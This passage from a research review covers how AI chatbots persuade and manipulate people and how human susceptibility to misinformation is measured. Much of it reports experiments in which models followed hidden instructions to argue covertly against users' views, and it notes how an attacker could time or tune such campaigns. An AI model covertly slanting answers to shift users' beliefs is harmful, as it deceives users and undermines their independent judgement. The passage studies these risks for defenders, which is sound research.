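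Manipulative instructions did sometimes increase the AI's influence. They strengthened more people's existing preferences in the investment task and led more people to switch to the other supplement in the health task. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the United States. A developer who tested a model only on British voters would therefore have little basis for predicting how Indian investors would respond.

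### Rankings that change with the task

If the propensity to manipulate were a stable trait, the model that manipulated most in one situation would tend to do so in others. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested this in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, using six models in simulated tasks without human participants. In one task, a model sold a product and answered a scripted buyer's questions. In another, it argued for a false statement before a jury of AI models. In a third, it decided how much to contribute to a village's common pool.

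Researchers ranked the models on each of five tasks by how much they manipulated when their instructions permitted it, then compared every pair of rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tasks put the models in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. The average correlation across the ten pairs was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate task manipulated least in the sale task.

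With only six models, the correlation for any one pair of tasks is very imprecise, although an average so close to zero counts against a strong common trait. The tasks also measured different things. The sales score was the share of answers that were misleading or false. The village score was the share of tokens a model kept for itself, which looks more like selfishness than manipulation. The debate score depended on whether the jurors changed their minds, so it mixed propensity with efficacy. These differences probably explain some of the disagreement between rankings, but averaging the tasks into one manipulation score would combine the same unlike quantities.

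Rankings of models by their persuasive effect on people look steadier, but the evidence is mixed. In two experiments by Chen and colleagues, with 19,145 participants and seven models, Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall, while xAI's Grok 4 ranked last or close to last on both issues tested. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between model families, but it had only three to five studies for each family, too few to rule out a difference.

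The order changes, however, when the results are separated by prompt. Chen and colleagues gave half the chatbots a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half an information prompt taken from the 2025 UK experiments. These are the results from their second experiment, in November 2025, as percentage-point changes in the share of people on the AI's side:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Higher of the two |
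|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. The margins of error are wide enough that models ranked next to each other could easily swap places, but chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's fall, because GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive with the information prompt in the first experiment.

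This result fits poorly with the information-density account. Chen and colleagues also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Use of sources and numbers had no clear relation to how much people changed their views. The strongest association was with calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. A chatbot may well suggest a phone call only after the person has changed their view. They also question the evidence from Lin and colleagues, who tested the importance of facts by forbidding models to use them, because such a ban might make a model argue worse in general.

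The UK experiments covered far more issues, and slowing the AI down in 2026 separately supported the idea that the amount of information matters. But Chen and colleagues randomly assigned the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. Current models probably often persuade through information density, but some evidently persuade in other ways.

### What a persuasiveness score can mean

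If a developer gives its new model a persuasiveness score of 12, the score can mean at most that one version of the model, under certain prompts, left a particular group of people an average of 12 points closer to the side it argued for than a particular control group. That result covers only the issues tested and the time of measurement. Such scores are useful for comparing models tested with the same procedure. OpenAI could have used them to notice the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that had the same name.

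The score would not measure whether the model manipulated anyone, since a model's propensity to manipulate can differ from its efficacy at changing beliefs. It also would not be an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. An attacker chooses the prompt, so a defender should compare models at their most persuasive. In the last column of the table, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about equal, although Claude leads by about 3 points when both prompts are weighted equally. Taking the higher of two uncertain estimates slightly overstates persuasiveness, and two prompts are very few, so a serious test would try many prompts and then repeat the best one on new people.

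The most informative score for the chatbot with a hidden sponsor would come from testing a model that used only true facts, hid its goal and spoke to people who had asked about the tax for their own reasons. Experiments with paid volunteers can measure how far such a conversation changes someone's beliefs, but not how many people would start one or stay to the end.

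## Estimating the effect in ordinary use

A chatbot can change a voter's opinion of a tax only if they discuss it, which seldom happens in ordinary life. To estimate how far an attacker could shift a whole population's beliefs, a defender therefore needs to know how many people the message reaches as well as how strongly it affects them.

### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. A person has to receive a message before they can accept it. In its simplest form, the calculation for a population is

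effect on the population = exposure × average effect on the people exposed

Suppose a chatbot shifts opinion on a tax by 10 points among voters who discuss the tax with it, and 3 per cent of voters do so. Average opinion among all voters then shifts by 0.3 points. Researchers running a survey experiment on the same chatbot would measure a 10-point effect, because they pay everyone in the treatment group to have the conversation, which raises exposure to 100 per cent.

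Multiplying a laboratory effect by real exposure can misestimate the effect in ordinary use, because people who choose to have a conversation differ from people paid to have one. Those who raise politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than average, which tends to make them harder to persuade. But someone who asks about a tax because they haven't made up their mind may be easier to persuade than a paid participant.

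The gap between experiments and ordinary life predates AI. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland was trying to explain why attitudes changed a lot in experiments but little in surveys. Political scientists have since run many field experiments in which campaigns contact randomly chosen voters. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analyzed 49 of these in 2018 and stated their conclusion in the title, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. But in 2016 the same researchers had reported that door-to-door conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people, although canvassers had to find residents willing to talk.

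### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of both steps. They first ran two survey experiments on 10,417 people, in which a chatbot and a campaign video were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. Their cost estimates use the 5-point figure.

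To estimate the video's effect in real life, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used the lowest, which gave an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 showings. At $50 per thousand showings, persuading one voter would cost $100.

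Adverts on Meta's platforms invited people to talk to the chatbot. The adverts cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If 5 in every 100 conversations change a voter's mind, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

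These figures are too favourable to the chatbot. They are based on the assumption that it keeps all of its experimental effect in real life while the video keeps only a hundredth, an imbalance that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If the video kept 14 per cent, the median expert estimate, persuading a voter by video would cost about $7. The chatbot is no longer cheaper once the video keeps a little over 2 per cent.

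Of 8,253 people who saw the advert offering $1, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Recruiting through Prolific could persuade only about 5,500, because it has about 110,000 active users in the United States. Newer models would raise these numbers somewhat, since Chen and colleagues found in later benchmarking experiments that chatbots had become more persuasive than campaign adverts, but they wouldn't make more people answer the advert.

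Campaigns met the same difficulty in the 2026 US midterm elections. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes one campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 people would engage 170 to 340 of them for that long. Even if one in ten of those changed their vote, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 votes.

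Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the $187 million or more that campaigns spent on AI-generated adverts, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because too many things affect an election for its result to reveal the effect of one kind of advert, and a mass-produced advert differs from a long conversation. The reply rate is more relevant to Simon's (2026) argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that being persuasive is the easy part for an AI and getting people's attention is difficult. Simon considers it harder still to change a view that someone already holds.

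### How often people discuss politics with a chatbot

A developer who slants a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay to reach people and can wait for users to bring up politics, but they seldom do. In a sample of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from late September 2026, 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked whom or what to vote for.

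Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 per cent of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5 per cent concerned elections or voting. The share about elections had therefore grown roughly tenfold in the six weeks before the vote.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Free Systems, gives a lower figure for ordinary months by counting only conversations mainly about politics. These made up about half a per cent of US conversations in April and May, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 per cent of them ended in advice or a recommendation. Eight states in the data held primaries in May, and a comparison with 22 states that voted later suggests that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20 per cent.

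All these figures come from one company's users, who may differ from people who use other chatbots. They also measure the share of conversations rather than the share of people exposed. At 0.51 per cent, someone who has 200 conversations during a campaign would have about one on the election.

### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured exposure and persuasion together. They built a chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email to use it. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The 4,423 people who enrolled could import their preferences from another assistant. For four weeks they used the chatbot for tasks such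 as planning trips, and their trust in it rose slightly.

The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks. A covert group of 1,422 used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. The other 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

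The model had a hidden instruction to make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only if the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Another model judged whether each mention fitted. If a closing paragraph seemed forced, the system deleted it before the user saw it.

Velez and his co-authors chose basic income, an issue on which people should have been easy to influence. Politicians rarely discuss it, so few Americans have firm views on it, and everyday questions lead to it naturally. Money and work came up in 4.5 per cent of conversations on the platform and economic problems in 1.8 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

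Even so, after five weeks the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group, though the researchers had expected it to reach nearly everyone. For every user in all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily digest and put suggested questions about money on the home page. Exposure rose to a final 60 per cent, a level that would have taken another 11 weeks to reach at the earlier pace.

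The mentions were also concentrated among certain people. Members of the covert group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant raised basic income in 3.4 per cent of them, or about 2.2 per person. If the mentions had been spread at random, only about 11 per cent of the group would have received none. Some people evidently don't talk to a chatbot about anything that leads to basic income, so an attacker would reach them very slowly.

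In the final survey, 2,566 people rated three statements about basic income on five-point scales. The table shows each effect in the direction the assistant argued, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the attitude measures.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Attitude, in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
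| Views on a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Rating of the chatbot as trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Rating of the chatbot as biased, in standard deviations | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert effect narrowly passed the preregistered statistical test, but its interval reaches down to zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and showed no sign of one building up.

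Some users noticed, and the covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. Because the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, the study can't show how many would have stopped using a product they weren't paid to use.

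### Why the covert effect was a tenth of the overt one

Low exposure and weak messages both contribute to the gap between 0.034 and 0.36, and their effects can be separated. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This is lower than the 60 per cent above, which counts any mention of basic income. If the instruction changed attitudes only through those conversations, dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives the average effect on the people the conversations reached, which Velez and colleagues estimate at 0.068.

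| Scenario | Exposure | Effect on people exposed | Effect on the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt conversation for everyone | about 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Covert mentions as strong as the overt conversation | 0.51 | 0.36 | about 0.18 |
| Covert mentions as they happened | 0.51 | 0.068 | about 0.034 |

Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two, and weaker messages for a factor of about five. The factor of five is uncertain because the interval around 0.068 runs from zero to 0.136. The overt conversation may have been anywhere from less than three times to many times as strong as the covert ones.

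Length is one likely reason for the difference. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Having more persuasive conversations didn't obviously increase the effect. The third of users whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further.

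Forgetting may also help explain why the covert mentions had a smaller effect than the overt conversation. The survey came immediately after the overt conversation but weeks after some of the covert mentions. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of a persuasive conversation was 0.14, about twice the figure for the whole sample. That comparison is tentative, because membership of this subgroup depended on how people used the chatbot. But it fits the laboratory evidence that well over half of a chatbot's effect can disappear within a month. If the effect of the overt conversation had faded to 40 per cent of its original size, it would also have been about 0.14. An attacker who needed opinions to shift only on polling day could avoid much of this loss by waiting until the last few days before the vote.

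Concealment does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In an earlier pilot on the same platform, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides, and paid participants to discuss the subject. Attitudes in the first group ended up 0.17 standard deviations more favourable, a difference that fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was too small to detect after nine. The researchers had not registered the pilot in advance, but it is closer than the main experiment to the case of the chatbot with a hidden sponsor, which gives slanted facts to a voter who is already discussing the tax. It is much harder to persuade people by slipping a subject into other conversations than by slanting the answers they get when they are already discussing it.

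### Limits in both directions

Several features of the study probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. Participants had a financial reason to keep talking to the chatbot, and the redesigned home page steered them towards economics. Opinions on the issue should also be fairly easy to change. Velez and his co-authors would expect an even smaller effect if the issue were abortion or a presidential race.

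Other features of the study limited the attacker. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and didn't post-train the model for persuasion, although such training had increased one model's effect by half in the UK experiments. They also didn't give the assistant slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a few weeks, while many people have consulted the same commercial chatbot for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which could have made them more wary.

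A developer who tried to influence users more aggressively would face other drawbacks. When the researchers replayed 437 opening messages under the overt instruction, a model trained to predict users' preferences scored the replies 0.41 standard deviations below the covert ones. A developer could instead tilt answers on many subjects towards one party. This would create far more opportunities for influence than targeting a single policy, but it would also give outside auditors more answers to compare.

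The study covers one issue and one style of instruction, so it can't set an upper limit on covert influence. But it is good evidence against the more specific fear that a developer could add a discreet line to a system prompt and within weeks shift users' opinions on a subject they hadn't asked about.

### Reasons to keep worrying

Velez and his colleagues warn that an effect this small could matter in a close election. Suppose a quarter of the 10 million people voting on a tax use the same slanted chatbot, and it moves 1 per cent of those users from No to Yes. Those 25,000 people would change the margin by 50,000 votes. The estimate of one percentage point is too imprecise to show that this would happen, but its interval includes effects more than three times as large.

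Attackers can use several channels at once. A voter might meet the same claim in a chatbot's answer, a search summary and a row of comments from fake accounts, and take the repetition for independent confirmation. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media may be cheaper than holding conversations. None of the experiments described here measured channels in combination, so they don't show whether the effects would add up. In an open campaign, the other side's messages may cancel out some of the effects, but a user who doesn't know that a chatbot is slanted has less reason to look for the other side.

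People are also relying more on chatbots. Claude had more users during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users grow to trust them. Free Systems adds that a small share of an enormous number of conversations still involves a great many people. It notes that political posts made up only about 6 per cent of what Facebook users saw, yet many people thought those posts could shape elections.

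Averages over all political conversations may also hide where influence is easiest. Anthropic found that people mostly asked Claude for information, but were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote in low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Few voters have firm opinions on these, and they may find little news coverage to check an answer against. If the proposed tax were a local ballot measure, the sponsored chatbot might reach only a small share of the electorate, but many of those voters would be undecided and would have asked for its help.

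## Measuring human susceptibility

Susceptibility is how readily a person changes belief or behaviour under a particular influence, so it depends on the influence and the circumstances as well as the person. For example, a voter who wants a chatbot's help with a local ballot measure may be easy to sway on that measure and almost impossible to sway on abortion. By contrast, engineers can repeat a measurement of an image classifier's error rate days later and get the same result, because its weights haven't changed.

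### Why a person has no fixed error rate

The 2025 review by Allred and colleagues describes many of these circumstances. People are more likely to accept a false statement if they find its source credible, and they tend to trust sources that seem to share their worldview. They are worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they rely on their feelings. Personality also matters. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) cites research in which people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. The usual explanation is that people with low self-esteem take in less of the message, while those with high self-esteem feel confident enough to reject it.

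Whether people expect persuasion also matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and all of them knew the conversation came from a campaign promoting that policy. The researchers varied only how they disclosed the chatbot's nature and purpose. The server running the chatbot never received the disclosures, so the chatbot could not adapt to them. Disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the persuasive effect. An experiment with clear labels may therefore underestimate how persuasive the same words would be without labels.

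Measuring susceptibility can also change it. People find a statement more believable after they have seen it before, so a false headline in a first survey may seem truer in the second. The starting position of a slider can pull answers towards it. People who have just rated the accuracy of some headlines also share fewer false ones afterwards, so a survey can slightly train the people who take it.

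### Discernment and response bias

If a training course cuts the share of false headlines that people believe from 40 to 20 per cent, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may only have learned to say "false" more often. To find out which, researchers also need to know how people respond to true headlines.

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every headline gives a reader some impression of truth, that true headlines give a stronger impression on average than false ones, and that the reader says "true" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Discernment is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is where the reader sets the threshold.

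Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, use the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

H is the hit rate, the share of true items a person calls true, and FA is the false-alarm rate, the share of false items they call true. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, and 80 per cent lies below 0.842, so z(0.8) is 0.842. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), measures discernment, and a d′ of zero means the person does no better than guessing. A negative c means a bias towards "true", and a positive c means a bias towards "false".

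Suppose someone rated 80 per cent of true items and 40 per cent of false items as true before the course, and 60 and 20 per cent afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(FA) | −0.253 | −0.842 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Threshold, c | −0.29 | 0.29 |

The person believes half as many falsehoods, but only because they now have a higher threshold for believing any claim. They are no better at telling falsehoods from truths, and they score 70 per cent both times on a test with equal numbers of true and false items.

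The change can do harm where most news is true. If 95 of every 100 items are true, the person believes one falsehood instead of two but rejects 38 truths instead of 19, so correct judgements fall from 79 to 61. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if believing one falsehood does more damage than rejecting 19 more truths. That may well be so for phone calls asking for a bank transfer, but it seems unlikely for ordinary news.

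Many researchers ask people to rate items on a scale instead of choosing between "true" and "false", and measure discernment as the difference between the average ratings of true and false items. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) calculated this difference for imaginary people who all had the same discernment but used a seven-point scale differently. Those who spread their ratings along the scale scored 1.00, while those who mostly answered 1 or 7 scored 2.18. A course that taught people to give more extreme ratings could therefore appear to double their discernment without improving it.

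Higham and his co-authors recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a measure that depends on the order of the ratings, not their size. The curve plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The area hardly changed between the imaginary groups.

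Whether real training appears to work has depended on the measure used. *Bad News* is an online game meant to inoculate players against misinformation by showing them weakened examples of manipulative techniques so that they resist the techniques later. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* found that playing it made people more likely to call posts false and did little, if anything, to improve their sensitivity to the difference between true and false posts. An earlier reanalysis of five data sets had found the same pattern. For one of those data sets, the original researchers had collected answers about three true posts but left them out of their report.

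Two larger analyses disagree, though both use signal detection. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation improved discrimination without adding bias. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that prebunking made thresholds stricter but didn't improve discrimination. The second analysis covered other kinds of training as well as inoculation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

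### Why people accept false statements

*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists three reasons people accept false claims as true (false alarms). They may be poor at telling true from false, they may have a low threshold for accepting any claim, or they may have a lower threshold for claims that favour their own side (myside bias). Each reason calls for a different remedy. Teaching people to check sources might help those with poor discernment, but it could be wasted on someone who checks only opponents' claims.

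Puebla and colleagues tested whether distraction makes people more gullible. They showed 634 people at Chilean universities 32 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true. For half the headlines, participants had to keep a five-digit number in mind while they judged. This slowed them down and made them worse at recalling the number, but it did not make them accept more false headlines.

Lasting differences between people mattered more. Participants who believed in pseudoscience accepted more false headlines, and so did those with high scores for "naïve scepticism", a habit of rejecting official or scientific claims without examining the evidence. A defender who measured only distrust of the news might therefore rate some of the most vulnerable people as resistant.

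Excessive doubt may be a more common mistake than excessive belief. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes work by the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues, who conclude that people are quite good at telling true from false and that bias more often leads them to reject truths than to accept falsehoods.

### The Misinformation Susceptibility Test

Until recently, most researchers chose their own headlines, so nobody knew whether two studies were measuring the same thing. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) tried to create a standard measure. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write thousands of fake headlines and took real ones from news outlets and other reliable sources. Experts helped them cut the collection to 100, which they gave to 409 Americans. The final test uses the 20 headlines,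 half of them real, that best distinguished people with good and poor discernment, and a shorter version uses eight.

One of the fake headlines is "Certain Vaccines Are Loaded with Dangerous Chemicals and Toxins", and one of the real ones is "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms by 2021". Besides the total score, researchers can calculate how well someone recognises real news, how well they recognise fake news, and whether they lean towards distrust or naivety. These extra scores matter because someone who calls every headline fake will correctly label all ten fake ones.

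The test is better suited to comparing large groups than to deciding which employee needs training. Its internal consistency, which reflects how far the items measure the same thing, is 0.79 out of a possible 1. The first group averaged 15.7 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.35. These figures imply a typical error of about 1.5 items in one person's score, so a score of 16 is compatible with a true level anywhere from 13 to 19. When participants retook the test eight or nine months later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.58, though some of them may really have changed in that time.

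Measures of susceptibility to misinformation hold up well in one respect, which is that rewording the question doesn't much change the results. In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues tested five common wordings, some about accuracy and others about reliability or manipulativeness, on 2,622 Americans and found consistent results. They also found that partisanship and myside bias explained susceptibility better than analytical thinking did.

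That last finding makes choosing headlines more delicate, because a set that favors one party will make its supporters look gullible. *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* warns that researchers' biases can easily affect the selection, and recommends testing headlines in advance. Two of the ten fake headlines in the full test disparage left-wingers, and none disparages right-wingers by name. Maertens and colleagues checked for items that worked differently for people of different ideologies and found none, but such a check can detect only individual odd items, not a slant that runs through the whole test.

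The Foundation for Freedom Online, an American campaign group, objects that researchers have used the test to portray young people and conservatives as especially susceptible, although participants see each headline without context. The group has its own political aims, but its point about context is fair, because outside a test people can see who published a story and look for other reports of it. Headlines also go out of date, so someone taking the test today could remember whether Hyatt removed the bottles.

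The test has a bigger gap for AI persuasion because it measures resistance to false headlines, which are only one of the threats a defender has to consider. The five facts about the proposed tax are all true, so a participant would have nothing to mark as fake, and someone with a perfect score might be swayed by the sponsored chatbot as easily as anyone else.

### What people say and what they do

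Instead of testing people, researchers sometimes ask them how susceptible they are. *The Online Misinformation Susceptibility Scale* has nine questions and an internal consistency of 0.92, higher than that of the headline test, but people can answer consistently and still misjudge themselves. Its correlation with a scale of fake-news detection is only −0.135, so it accounts for less than 2 per cent of the differences in people's detection scores. Its developers cite this correlation as evidence of strong validity because it is statistically significant, but even a tiny correlation can be significant in a large sample.

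*Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* describes a better self-report, a 15-question scale whose correlations with headline and claim tests ranged from 0.52 to 0.64. The scale would be useful in a survey with no room for a full test, though it leaves more than half of the variation in test scores unexplained.

Both kinds of measure concern beliefs, but a change in belief may not predict a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on actions such as signing a petition. Conversations from which people said they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.85. The corresponding correlation for behaviour was −0.16, too small to distinguish from zero. Telling the model to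 provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour.

If this pattern holds more widely, a developer who ranks models by their effect on a 100-point attitude scale could overlook the model that is best at getting people to act. The pattern also limits what defenders can infer about behavior from the evidence on information density, because nearly all of that evidence concerns attitudes.

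Allred and colleagues try to connect beliefs and actions in their 2026 model of cognitive security. In the model, a person first weighs new information against earlier beliefs, with limited attention and more trust in some sources than others. The person then compares the likely gains and losses of each action. Emotion and goals affect how large those gains and losses seem. Researchers can observe three results: whether people can tell true from false when asked, what they do in a task, and what they pass on to others.

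People can share a story without believing it. Suppose a man thinks a rumour has a 30 per cent chance of being true. In a simplified calculation, he gains 1 from sharing something true and loses 1 from sharing something false, so the expected value of sharing is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, and he keeps quiet. If he also gains 0.5 from contact with his friends, the total becomes 0.1 and he shares a story that he thinks is probably false. Teaching him to recognise falsehoods would not help much, because he already doubts the story.

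The model reproduces how belief in a statement rises with repetition, accounting for 86 per cent of the variation in data from an earlier experiment. That is encouraging, but the data were averages for one well-known effect, and a model with this many adjustable parts could fit many patterns. The group also argues that attitudes and beliefs are only indirect signs of cognitive security, because researchers need a true answer to compare them with. By that standard, a 10-point change in support for a tax does not in itself show that anyone has become less secure.

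### Who takes part and who leaves

Participants may guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The disclosure experiment offers some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced the effect. If they had merely been trying to please the researchers, it should have increased the effect by making the desired answer clearer. But some may have thought the researchers hoped to see them resist, so the experiment can't rule out a wish to please altogether. Asking people to act in a way that requires some sacrifice is a better safeguard than asking for another rating.

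Dropout causes a different error. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, about 19 per cent of the people who entered the main phase did not complete the final survey. If the same share left each group, and everyone who left the covert group had been persuaded as strongly as people in the overt conversation (by 0.36 standard deviations), the overall covert effect would rise from 0.034 to about 0.10. That would still be much smaller than the overt effect. A study of serious harm could not rely on such a calculation, because the people most important to count, those whom a chatbot had made ill, might be the least likely to fill in a survey.

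Participants can also differ from the public before a study begins. The 409 people who helped to develop the headline test came from Prolific, the website for paid participants, and got 79 per cent of the 20 headlines right. When the polling company YouGov gave the test to Americans, they got about two-thirds right, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*. The gap is large, given that guessing earns 50 per cent. Some of it may be due to the headlines' age or how the researchers selected them, but it would still be risky to treat the people on one website as typical of a country.

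Findings from one country can't be assumed to hold in another. Much of what researchers know comes from narrow samples in a few countries, as the psychologist Hyunjin Koo told PsyPost in *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* found that after training, people in Asia used more lenient thresholds, while people in Europe and Oceania used stricter ones. The relation between belief and action may also vary by country. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health but more likely to act on them.

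### How an average can hide severe harm

*Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* shows that an average can be misleading. In two experiments, 543 people in Belgium and the UK made 108,600 judgements about statements over five sessions in 33 days. Repetition made statements more believable on average, but across sessions many people consistently showed a small effect or almost none, while a few consistently showed a large one. A campaign based on repetition would therefore work mainly on those few people.

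Comparing averages can fail to detect harm that is severe but rare. In a hypothetical experiment, ten thousand people use a chatbot for a year and ten thousand do not. Researchers measure everyone's mental health on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. The chatbot has no effect on most users, but one in a thousand becomes delusional, and their score drops by 50 points. Ten people suffer terribly, but the group's average falls by only 0.05 points, or 0.0025 standard deviations. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2.5 million people in each group.

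The average would even rise, by 0.05 points, if the other 9,990 users each gained a tenth of a point because they enjoyed the company. A report of a small average benefit would be accurate, but it would hide the ten cases.

Counting severe cases works much better than averaging. Ten cases among users and none in the other group would be strong evidence of harm. But if ten people in each group would have fallen ill anyway, researchers would be comparing 20 cases with 10, and that difference could still be due to chance. Most persuasion experiments are too small even for counting cases. An experiment with 1,000 users has a 37 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up one in a thousand people, and if it finds no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand.

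Defenders who worry about rare harm should report how many people changed greatly and follow up with them. They can also recruit more people who are likely to be vulnerable, but that raises an ethical problem.

### The worst-case attack on people

Engineers can search for the most damaging attack on a classifier because it can't suffer, but researchers may not do the same to people. Akbulut and colleagues write that it is not defensible to induce real harm in experiments on humans, and cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US commission. The Zurich researchers who secretly sent AI accounts into a Reddit forum met strong objections even though they weren't trying to hurt anyone. In the engineers' formula, the set S of attacks that an ethics committee permits is much smaller than the set a criminal would use, so the strongest effect researchers find is only a lower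 limit on what is possible.

One way to measure susceptibility is to give people something small to lose. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants who acted on their view risked only a small bonus, about $3 in the policy studies. The civic groups they could support were fictitious, as were the funds and supplements, so a bad choice could harm nobody. Afterwards, participants watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it.

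The researchers prevented participants from leaving the browser window so that they would not discover that the civic groups were invented. This also kept participants from checking claims elsewhere, which is people's best ordinary defence and often what stops a fraudster, so the experiment may exaggerate people's susceptibility. It may also understate it, because someone who risks three dollars feels little of the fear or hope that a real fraudster exploits.

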